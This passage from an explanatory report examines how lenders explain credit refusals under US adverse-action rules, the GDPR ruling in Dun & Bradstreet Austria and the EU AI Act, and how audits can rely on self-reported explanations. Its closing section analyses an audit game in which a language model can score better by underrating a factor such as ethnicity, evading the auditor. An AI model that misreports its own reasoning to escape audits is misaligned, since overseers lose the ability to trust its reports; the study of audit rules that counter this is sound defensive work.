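All three support using a reference near the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who barely qualified. One of the CFPB's two examples makes this comparison. Using such a reference also serves the educational purpose, because applicants want to know where they fell short of qualifying, and this may be quite different from where they fall short of an excellent customer.

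In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the applicant's default probability of 0.294 is −0.88 in log-odds and the threshold of 0.25 is −1.10, so the applicant missed approval by 0.22. But the procedure explains the applicant's distance from the reference, which is at −4.12. That gap is 3.24, nearly fifteen times as large, and most of it is the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

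The law supports using a nearby reference but does not require it, since the CFPB's other example uses the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues consider using the closest point on the approval boundary, but note that the boundary is itself an estimate. A lender would also have to explain to its customers why it compared each of them with a different reference.

### Joint effects

It is harder to decide how to treat joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a delinquency (a late payment) and several inquiries. The short history and high utilisation add a combined 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

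| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. An applicant who needed a reduction of 3.5 to qualify could therefore get it by correcting either omitted factor, but not by correcting just one of the named factors. If the high utilisation were an error in the credit record, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

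Ranking factors by how much the score falls when each is corrected alone also fails to select the best pair to correct. The notice would name the short history and the high utilisation, but correcting both would lower the score by only 4, because correcting either one already removes their joint effect. Correcting the delinquency and the inquiries would lower it by 5.5. The best pair is the delinquency with either the history or the utilisation, which would lower it by 7.

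Shanklin and colleagues also raise the opposite case, in which ranking factors by their individual effects fails completely. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method assigns none of the penalty to either factor. The Shapley calculation more sensibly assigns half to each.

The law doesn't resolve this. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but a notice doesn't report amounts, so nothing in it has to add up. The notice's educational purpose favours naming whatever would help the applicant most. That depends on whether the applicant will correct one factor or several, and on which factors they can change. People can pay down a card within months, but can lengthen their credit history only by waiting.

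In this example the lender could avoid the problem by giving all four reasons, as the CFPB's guidance allows. Much of the difficulty comes from listing only two, and a lender gains little by doing so. The problem remains for models with more factors, however, and a lender can also change the ranking by grouping features differently. If it treated history and utilisation as one group, that group would contribute 4 and rank first.

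### How often the reasons change

Several recent studies measure how often an applicant's reasons change, and the answer depends on what else changes.

The worst case is when the explanation changes even though the method, model and applicant stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example in which a model refuses a loan with high confidence, yet different runs produce entirely different top three features. The paper reports substantial disagreement across several data sets and types of model. It also finds that measures based on the size of the attributions can suggest stability while the top-ranked features change, so a lender who relies only on those measures may miss the problem. A notice should not contain such variation, and an exact calculation over a few groups of features avoids it.

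The choice of reference has a large effect too, even among references near the threshold. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and trained a model made of many decision trees. (Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) They explained the refusals of 2,000 applicants using six groups of features, comparing each applicant with 50 approved references from a narrow band just inside the threshold. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked those the model treated most like the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32 percent of the applicants.

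One applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The table gives the three groups that matter most in this case.

| Group of features | Contribution, random references | Contribution, similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Revolving credit (balance, limit and utilisation) | −0.07 | 1.14 |

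The random references also used 53 percent of their credit on average, so the applicant's utilisation didn't stand out, but only about half of them had any delinquency. The similar references had all been delinquent but used 27 percent of their credit. Revolving credit is the leading reason when the applicant is compared with the similar references, but it would not appear in the notice if the random references were used. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was especially large. Both explanations are correct, since each accounts for the whole difference between the applicant and the chosen references.

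Random references from just above the pass mark are close to the CFPB's first example, which uses averages over people who just passed. A lender would have difficulty arguing that a method produces "substantially similar" results if it gives a different leading reason for a third of applicants. However, the notice usually lists several reasons and need not rank them, so counting changes in the leading reason overstates how much the notice changes. For the legal question, a lender needs to know how often the whole set of reasons changes, which the 32 percent figure doesn't measure.

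Refitting the model had a much smaller effect. Sudjianto and Burakov rebuilt it with two other software libraries, keeping the applicants and references fixed, and the leading reason stayed the same for 94 to 97 percent of applicants. But only about 80 to 87 percent of the original random references still passed under the new models, so a lender that redraws its references after each update would probably see the leading reason change more often. The refitted models were also very similar in design, and the study didn't test training on newer data.

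A theoretical result suggests that refitting a model can change feature rankings far more when features are not grouped. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. Retraining can make the model rely on one correlated feature instead of another, and a faithful ranking must then change too.

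In the paper's example, annual income and the ratio of debt to income can each come out as the leading reason in about half of 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point. This illustrates how bad the problem can get and is not a measured rate for actual lenders. Sudjianto and Burakov avoided one source of such swaps by putting balance, limit and utilisation into one group, which may partly explain why their results were so stable.

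*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. But the law requires a credit refusal notice to give the reasons behind the actual refusal. If one model made the decision and the lender averages explanations over 20 models, the notice may name a factor that the deciding model barely used. Averaging is safe only if the lender also makes its decisions with the averaged model.

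By the same logic, a lender whose reasons change after retraining has not necessarily broken the law. If the old model relied on income and the new one relies on debt-to-income ratio, both notices are accurate. The change hurts applicants who act on a reason that no longer matters by the time they reapply. Switching to a different type of model may have a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that a tree-based model and a linear model can classify the same people identically yet require quite different changes for approval.

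Studies of overall feature importance tend to be more reassuring. *CredWise* (2026) compares importance rankings for a credit model in 2017 and 2018 and finds a rank correlation of 0.9959, even though utilisation in particular had shifted between the training period and 2018. But such rankings average over thousands of people, so the reasons for individual applicants could change in ways that offset each other and leave the averages unchanged.

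*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) is more informative because it shows which features change rank across models. Using data on credit card defaults in Taiwan, it finds that the strongest and weakest features keep their ranks, while the ranks of others vary widely. It concludes that a highly ranked feature with an unstable rank may be unsuitable as a reason in a notice. But dropping such a feature could breach the legal rule against omitting a principal reason, so a lender that finds unstable reasons should change the model or the grouping instead.

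Small differences between applicants can also change the reasons. One cause is that a decision tree's predictions jump at certain values. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender can't sensibly explain why two very similar people on either side of a jump get such different scores, though they accept that the jumps may be small when a model combines many trees. The other cause is the limit on how many reasons are listed. If only four are listed and the fourth and fifth largest contributions are 0.31 and 0.30, a trivial difference in the applicant's record decides which one appears.

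### Turning features into words

Someone must put the features into words before a list of their contributions can serve as a notice. This step fits the explanation to its reader, but it can introduce errors even when the calculation is correct.

Ambiguity usually comes from grouping variables. Revolving credit contributed 1.14 in the case above, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this doesn't show whether the reason was a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The applicant had roughly the same limit as the similar references but owed about twice as much, so high utilisation is a plausible reason. The wording matters because it suggests what the applicant should do. Someone who reads "credit limit too low" may ask for a higher limit, while someone who reads "balance too high" will try to pay it down.

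An accurate label can also mislead. In the comparison with random references, the same applicant's second reason was the age of their credit history. Their oldest account was over 24 years old, compared with an average of less than 7 years for the references. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that, at high utilisation, a longer history meant higher risk. A notice listing "length of credit history" would satisfy the rule that lenders must name the factors they scored, which doesn't require them to explain how each factor counted. Nearly every reader would conclude that the history was too short.

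Credit analysts might prefer to report what actually indicates risk. Sudjianto and Burakov propose measuring this by how much the log-odds of default change when one learns a characteristic after knowing the rest of the record. If learning someone's utilisation raises their probability of default from 10 to 20 percent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the measure is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. For the applicant with the old account, it is 2.01 for delinquency, 1.05 for revolving credit and 0.04 for the age of the history. These values fit an expert's intuition much better than the contributions against random references do. But Sudjianto and Burakov stress that the measure is not an adverse action reason, because it describes the applicant's risk and not how the applicant's score differs from those of people who passed.

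The better solution is to make the model itself easier to explain. Nair and colleagues required their network's predicted risk to move in only one direction for six of the ten features, so that a longer credit history could never raise it. The constrained network distinguished defaulters from others slightly better on new data than an unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If a lender using such a model gives "length of credit history" as a reason for refusal, readers can correctly assume that the history was too short. This is a good reason for lenders to try the constraint, although it may reduce accuracy in other cases, since this was one result on simulated data.

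Lenders also make clerical mistakes. Nair and colleagues' own table of ten features describes the amount past due as total debt, and accounts 60 days past due as accounts 30 days past due. These errors are harmless in a research paper, but in a lender's dictionary of reasons they would make every notice that used those entries false, and no test of the model or the explanation method would reveal them.

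Standard forms create a similar risk. Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. According to the regulation's appendix, as quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, a lender doesn't meet its duty by ticking the closest reason if that was not the factor it used. It has to add the real reason, even if the familiar phrase would be easier for the applicant to understand.

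### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

Many lenders buy explanation tools from specialist companies. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test how well such tools help prepare disclosures for individual applicants, manage the risk of unlawful discrimination and oversee models generally. Seven companies took part, including Zest AI, Fiddler AI and H2O.ai. FinRegLab also consulted more than 75 experts from lenders, technology companies, advocacy groups and research institutions.

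FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some techniques gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, but no tool or technique was best at every task. Results depended on choosing a tool that suited the model and the task, and on interpreting its output with knowledge of the data. A lender therefore needs results showing how well a tool selects reasons for refusal on the lender's own type of model, and can't rely on a vendor's general claim that the tool is accurate.

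The traditional way to reduce a disparity between groups is to find the features that contribute most to it and then remove or adjust them. In its discrimination tests, FinRegLab found that automatically generating many alternative models gave better options, with more accurate predictions and smaller disparities. This method did not require explanations first, but adverse action notices still do, because lenders must by law give their reasons.

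### Tests for a lender

A lender can find most of these problems before it sends any notices. It should take a sample of refused applicants, change one thing at a time and count how often the set of reasons in the notice changes.

| What the lender changes | What it keeps fixed | Likely cause if the reasons change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it just runs the explanation again | Model, applicant and references | Random noise in the method |
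| The references, within the band near the threshold | Model and applicant | A choice of comparison that the lender must justify |
| The applicant's record, by a trivial amount | Model and references | A near tie between factors, or a jump in the model |
| The random starting point or the training data | Applicant and references | Models that rely on different factors |

The reasons should never change when the lender reruns the explanation. With six groups and 50 references, an exact calculation needs at most 3,200 model outputs per applicant, so there is little excuse for random error. Drawing new references for every run would reintroduce that error, so the lender should save the ones it used. Regulation B sets no acceptable rate for other changes in the reasons. A lender should at least compare its reasons with those from a method like the CFPB's examples, and review each case where a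 reason disappears from the notice.

After retraining, the comparison is worth running twice, once with the old references and once with new ones. If the reasons change only with the new references, the model still treats the applicant much the same, and the lender can fix the problem by choosing its references more carefully.

Stable reasons can still be wrong, so the lender also has to test faithfulness. For each refusal, it can replace each factor with the reference's value, alone and in pairs, and look for omitted factors that lower the score more than a named one. This would catch the short history and high utilisation in the joint-effects example. The lender needs to test pairs because some penalties apply when either of two factors is bad, so if both are bad, replacing only one doesn't remove the penalty. If replacing an omitted factor alone would have led to approval, the lender should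 normally add that factor to the notice.

These tests cover only the model. The lender must also record which stage led to each refusal, so that it doesn't send the model's reasons to an applicant rejected by an employee.

To test the wording of a notice, the lender can show it to people who haven't seen the model's output and ask what they would change in the applicant's record. The lender then makes that change and runs the model again. If the readers suggest lengthening a 24-year credit history and that raises the predicted risk, the notice has misled them, even though it named a factor the model used.

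## The right to an explanation in the European Union

Refused applicants in the European Union can ask for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers automated decisions of every kind, not only those about credit. The GDPR lets people ask any organisation what data it holds on them. If the organisation uses the data to make automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

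The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information". The leading interpretation comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a dispute over a phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian woman, known as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the rating. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

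The company had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

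That court had to decide what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert said the company should disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value (an age band, for example). The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

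According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had led to her being refused a contract costing €10 a month. The Administrative Court therefore asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much CK was entitled to know and whether she must be able to verify what she was told.

### The procedure "actually applied"

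The Court of Justice held that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must therefore be faithful. A company can't meet this requirement by describing how it normally scores people, or by offering a plausible account that it never checked against the model.

If CK never received the profile that the operator relied on, she is entitled to get it from Dun & Bradstreet. If the company produced one result for the operator and told her about another, it must explain the difference and the procedure behind the result that led to the refusal. An accurate explanation of the favourable score would not be enough, because the operator did not base its refusal on that score.

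The word "actually" also affects what companies have to store. The operator refused CK before October 2019, and the Court ruled in February 2025. A company that retrained its model in between would still have to explain the old one, so it needs to keep each version and the data it entered into it.

It is less clear whether post-hoc explanations qualify. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) calls them second-hand explanations but says the law may eventually accept them. Counterfactuals seem more likely to qualify than attributions, because a company can test them. If it says a different address would have led to approval, it can enter that address and observe the result. An attribution depends partly on a reference input, which may have played no part in the decision.

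### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that the company must explain the procedure, however complex the model is, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. Merely handing over a complex formula doesn't satisfy the GDPR, and neither does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

EU law therefore separately requires that the reader be able to understand the explanation. In this respect it is stricter than the US duty to give principal reasons, under which a lender may name a factor without explaining why it matters. The explanation must also be faithful, so a clear account of a procedure that the company didn't use still breaks the rule.

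The Court considered whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation, but required "relevant information" instead. A company may therefore omit some information, but the Court gave no rule for deciding what. Bauer and colleagues think the right could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters if these help the person understand the result. That is plausible for a scorecard with ten factors, but a list of thousands of parameters would be as unreadable as the formulas the Court rejected.

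The Court suggested that the Administrative Court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Bauer and colleagues infer that the Court had counterfactual explanations in mind, but the Court did not require them.

A weakness of counterfactuals is that the lender can choose which ones to disclose, as an example from Bauer and colleagues shows. An applicant, Bob, scores 640, which is too low for a loan. He would score above 700 if he earned 60,000 a year instead of 40,000, if he used 30 percent of his available credit instead of 85 percent, or if he had fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. All three statements are true, so the lender could disclose any of them. If Bob would also have been approved with a different ethnicity, the lender has an obvious motive to leave that out. Testing the disclosed counterfactuals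 on the model would confirm them but would not reveal the omission.

A counterfactual's usefulness also depends on what the person wants to do with it. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people subject to a decision mainly want to know how to change it, so it favours explanations that are easy to understand and suggest actions. According to the Court, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people give their view and contest the decision. Telling Bob to earn 20,000 more gives him a goal but no grounds for objecting. If the lender used an address that he left years ago, he needs to know that to contest the decision.

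### Checking the explanation against the decision

The Administrative Court had asked whether CK must be able to determine if the decision was really based on the information she received. The Court of Justice did not answer this question separately. It held that the company must explain what it actually did, and noted that another part of Article 15 lets people check the accuracy of their personal data. The judgment therefore gives CK a right to a true explanation but does not clearly give her the means to verify it.

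A loan applicant can still compare the explanation with the decision. Suppose a company rates her 80, 70 and 90 on three factors and tells her that it weighted them equally. Her score should be the average, 80. If the company gave the lender a score of 35, she can reject the explanation without knowing anything else about the model, because no weighted average of these ratings can be below 70.

A matching score proves much less, because her score would also be 80 if the company really gave the first factor half the weight and the other two a quarter each. To distinguish the two rules, she needs another person's record. For someone rated 40, 70 and 90, equal weights give about 67 and the unequal weights give 60. The expert's list of a year's scores would have allowed this test, provided it included the data behind each score.

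### Trade secrets and other people's data

Such a list contains other people's personal data, and a company may also regard its scoring rule as a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal either, it must give the information to the competent supervisory authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

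A national law can't decide in advance whether protecting a trade secret outweighs a person's right of access. Austria had a provision that generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The two interests have to be weighed case by case, and the person should still receive some information.

An authority that holds the model and other people's records could run the tests that CK can't. The Administrative Court had suggested this by asking whether the authority or court must independently verify the company's information. The Court of Justice told authorities and courts to balance the interests, but did not expressly tell them to test the explanation. An authority could therefore follow the judgment, protect the trade secret and still pass on a false explanation.

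Procedures also differ between countries. Bauer and colleagues report that Austria's data protection authority can review secret material in private, whereas people in Germany can enforce this right only in civil courts. These courts can bar disclosure to outsiders but can't withhold the material from the opposing party, so a company that shows its model to the judge also shows it to the applicant. The German scoring company Schufa has responded cautiously by using only logistic regression and boosted decision trees, giving consumers simplified explanations in an app, and reserving full details for data protection authorities.

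### National decisions since the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make companies aware of the right to information about credit scoring. According to Bauer and colleagues, a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, was more specific in 2025, when it ordered a credit bureau to disclose how each piece of data entered the score, how much weight it had, and what the score would have been without it.

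The last of these demands describes a calculation in which the company leaves out one item, runs the model again and reports the difference. Like correcting one factor at a time in a US credit notice, this can miss a penalty that either of two factors is enough to trigger. Many models can't run with a value missing, so the company has to choose a substitute. Replacing a person's income with the average may give a very different result from replacing it with the lowest income on record.

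Explanations like these can also require old training data as a reference. The GDPR allows organisations to reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, so a company might have to break one part of the regulation to obey another. Bauer and colleagues note that neither the Bayreuth court nor the Court of Justice discussed this conflict. In their reading, both courts assumed that such use is lawful.

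### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds a right to an explanation. The right applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure, which are also on the list.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the AI Act. Under that text, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

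Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It can therefore apply when a loan officer reads a low score and refuses the application. The explanation must then cover both the score and the officer's decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires member states to give consumers the right to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks.

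Article 13 requires a provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use, with information about accuracy and robustness and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. A bank that buys a scoring system may depend on this information to answer a request under Article 86. Krutský and colleagues report that experts dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. They recommend that deployers who want to check a system against their own expertise prioritise stable explanations that allow this comparison.

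The two articles now apply from different dates. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amended *Article 113* postpones the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

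Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It is in a different chapter from the postponed provisions, its wording is unchanged, and none of the exceptions listed in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* covers it. Deployers must therefore provide explanations 16 months before providers must give them the information they may need.

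However, a transitional rule may mean that the right applies to almost no systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market before their application date, December 2027, fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit-scoring system now in use was on the market before that date. If the rule covers Article 86, nobody can use the right before December 2027, and systems without significant design changes may stay exempt after that. One argument against this reading is that it makes Article 86's August 2026 date pointless, even though the legislators left that date in place.

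The exemption drew criticism before the Omnibus passed. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the law, as warning that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. A lender that retrains its model every few months would need to know when retraining counts as a significant change in design.

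The GDPR right has no such gap, so it is more useful for now. It could still change, because the European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### No numerical standard

Neither the Court of Justice nor Articles 13 and 86 set a minimum score for an explanation's faithfulness or stability, or prescribe a method for measuring either. *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that current law doesn't specify what makes an explanation sufficient or how to verify its fidelity.

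A threshold would achieve little if companies could choose their own test. An authority with the archived model could use the checks in the table, which don't need a threshold, although the law leaves questions open about each one.

| What the company states | How an authority can check it | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These data produced the score | Run the archived model on them and compare the result with the score the lender received | How long the company must keep the model and data |
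| Different data would have led to approval | Enter the different data and see whether the model approves | How many such alternatives the company must disclose |
| The company weighted the factors in a certain way | Use the stated weights to predict other people's scores | How large the errors may be when the explanation simplifies the model |
| Certain factors contributed most | Recalculate the contributions with other reasonable references | Which reference to use, and how much the ranking may change |

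A company that fails either of the first two checks has given a false explanation, which a judge can recognize without a numerical standard. The other two checks require someone to decide how much error or variation is acceptable. Stability is the less regulated of the two, because the words "actually applied" at least tie an explanation to what happened, while the Court did not address applicants with nearly identical records who receive different explanations.

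### The SAFE proposal

Bauer and colleagues, who published both papers through SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, want a new, independent intermediary to fill this gap. Lenders and scoring companies would give it their models, the necessary training data and the documentation. It would then produce explanations for people who ask, without showing them the models.

A refused applicant would receive a plain-language report giving feature contributions, realistic counterfactuals and the uncertainty of both. Supervisors would receive a report on the whole model, covering the features it relies on most, the stability of its explanations and its results for different demographic groups. The 2026 paper adds that regulators should accredit intermediaries before they start work. An intermediary could not both advise a lender on a model's design and certify that model's explanations.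 Regulators would look more closely at any intermediary that depended on a few large clients.

The main advantage is that lenders would no longer choose how to explain their own decisions. In Bob's case, the intermediary would have no motive to hide the counterfactual that revealed discrimination. It could also make lenders' explanations comparable by using the same type of reference for all of them. Bauer and colleagues also argue that courts and authorities often lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a set of attributions or counterfactuals explains a decision well enough.

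But the proposal fits poorly with the judgment. Bauer and colleagues want the intermediary to decide what information a person receives, whereas the Court held that the competent authority or court must weigh trade secrets against the person's right of access. A private company could advise on that decision but not make it. The lender would also keep its own duty to explain under the GDPR. Bauer and colleagues warn that if the lender's explanation differed from the intermediary's, applicants could use the discrepancy to claim damages. This is an advantage for applicants, since a discrepancy cast doubt on Dun & Bradstreet's account.

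They raise several other objections themselves. A public agency might be slow and short of expertise, while a private intermediary would take money from the companies whose models it explains. Copying models and personal data to another organisation creates a security risk. Under data protection law, an intermediary that processes the data on a lender's behalf must follow the lender's instructions, so it can't be fully independent. Sharing responsibility with the lender would avoid this but bring many more legal duties.

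Independence would not make the explanations faithful either, because the intermediary would use the same post-hoc methods. A badly chosen standard reference would mislead every lender's applicants in the same way. Bauer and colleagues suggest pilot programmes, judged by how quickly reports arrive, how often contested decisions are resolved, how much non-compliance comes to light and how satisfied users are. An intermediary could do well on speed and satisfaction even if its reports gave the wrong reasons for refusals, so a pilot should also test a sample of reports against the models.

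A supervisor could get some of the same benefits without collecting every model. It could prescribe how lenders choose references and counterfactuals, require them to archive their models, and test a random sample of explanations on site. Lenders would still write their own explanations, but they would not know which ones the supervisor would check.

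## Audits that rely on the audited company's own explanations

Surprise checks are useful because an honest explanation could help a refused applicant sue the lender for discrimination or a regulator fine it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting adversarial when the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests. It contrasts this with cooperative settings, such as a company developing a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Both the company and the doctors want the most informative explanation, whereas a bank that has refused a loan wants one that nobody can contest. Most research on explanation methods assumes cooperation, but the law mainly demands explanations where the parties' interests conflict.

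People learn to trust a human expert whose explanations keep turning out to be right, and the expert has a reason to be honest because they would lose that trust by giving a bad explanation. Bordt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the exchange happens only once or the recipient can't test the explanation. Both conditions usually hold for a refused applicant, though not for an auditor.

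A company's explanation is most believable when it hurts the company. If a bank's explanation lists ethnicity as a factor, an auditor can take that seriously, because the bank had good reason to leave it out. An explanation that clears the bank is much weaker evidence, because a fair bank and an unfair one would both want to supply it. Several research groups have produced misleading explanations that made discriminatory models look fair.

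### How much a provider can choose

A company can get a convenient explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, even for an expert who can inspect the whole model, so every post-hoc method relies on assumptions. The company chooses the method and its parameters, influences the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and, for some methods, chooses the reference data.

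They illustrate the first choice with one person from an income data set with 12 features and one model made of decision trees. Four methods explained the same prediction but gave the features very different scores. A version of SHAP gave the first feature a high score, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. A bank could run all four and submit the result it liked best, and the auditor would still receive the correct output of a published method.

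Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims in adversarial settings, and they don't think testing solves the problem. At best, an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases, the examiner would do better to ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. If a society is unwilling to give companies any discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid black-box models and require ones that people can interpret directly.

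Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, extend the argument to models that treat groups equally in their results but not in their reasoning. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. They claim that post-hoc methods structurally cannot certify that a model has no such bias, because observational data can't settle the question without causal assumptions. An explanation could still help an auditor find a fault, since their claim is only about certification.

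One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a regulator could prescribe the explanation method, its parameters and the reference data, much as US credit law already limits how lenders select their stated reasons. The company would still choose the model, but it could no longer compare several explanations of a decision and submit the most favorable one.

Auditors can also test the explanation by changing the input, for example by checking whether a different ethnicity changes the decision. Bordt and colleagues would say that this makes the explanation redundant, which is true if auditors can make unlimited queries. If their queries are limited, they have to choose which factors to test, and the company's explanation is an obvious guide. But following it lets the company influence what gets tested.

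### The verification game

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem as a game between an auditor and a language model. The model answers a question and rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor in the input influenced its answer. A factor's true influence is the probability that replacing it with a random alternative would change the answer. The auditor selects some factors, tries a few replacements for each and records how often the answer changes.

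For each audited factor, the model's score is minus the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence, so 0 is the best possible score. With p for the rating, Δ for the true influence and n for the number of replacements, the expected score is

−(p − Δ)² − Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is zero when the rating is true. The second comes from measurement noise and doesn't depend on the rating, so if a factor is certain to be audited, the model does best by rating it truthfully. If the model can avoid the audit, it also avoids the second term.

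Suppose there are two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5. The auditor can audit one factor on average and tries three replacements for each factor audited. The measured influence can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful rating of 0.5 never matches it exactly. That rating's average penalty is 0.25/3, or about 0.083.

If the auditor selects each factor with a chance proportional to its rating, a truthful model has each factor audited half the time and scores −0.083. A model that rates both factors 0 is never audited and scores 0. If the auditor instead selects each factor with a fixed chance of one half, the truthful model still scores −0.083, but the model that rates both factors 0 scores −0.333, because a rating of 0 adds a squared error of 0.25 to the noise.

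| The model's ratings | Audits follow the ratings | Audits ignore the ratings | 10 percent of audits ignore the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the truth) | −0.083 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 0 and 0 (nothing) | 0 | −0.333 | −0.033 |

The advantage of reporting nothing in this example depends on the assumption that the auditor does no tests when all the ratings are 0. A real auditor would find such a report suspicious. But even without this assumption, a model can still score better by underreporting a factor if some factors change its decision more often than others. Suppose a lending model's decision always changes when income changes, and changes half the time when ethnicity changes. Truthful ratings of 1 and 0.5 lead the auditor to test ethnicity a third of the time, for an expected score of −0.028. If the model rates income 1 and ethnicity 0, the auditor tests only income, every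 test confirms the rating, and the model scores a perfect 0.

Measurement noise disappears when a factor always or never changes the answer, so a company loses nothing by reporting such factors truthfully. The incentive to hide a factor therefore arises when it changes the answer only some of the time. Many cases of discrimination fit this description, such as a model in which ethnicity changes only the close decisions.

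Giving the model a bonus for each audited factor it reports creates the opposite problem. The model can rate a factor that had no influence slightly above 0 and score higher whenever the squared error is smaller than the bonus. The explanation then lists factors that had no effect.

### A minimum chance of audit

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose reserving part of the budget for audits that ignore the ratings, so that every factor has some minimum chance of being tested. The rest of the budget can still follow the ratings, without increasing the total. They prove that reporting truthfully scores better than reporting nothing once the reserved share exceeds a threshold, and they report that 10 percent is enough in almost all of their test cases.

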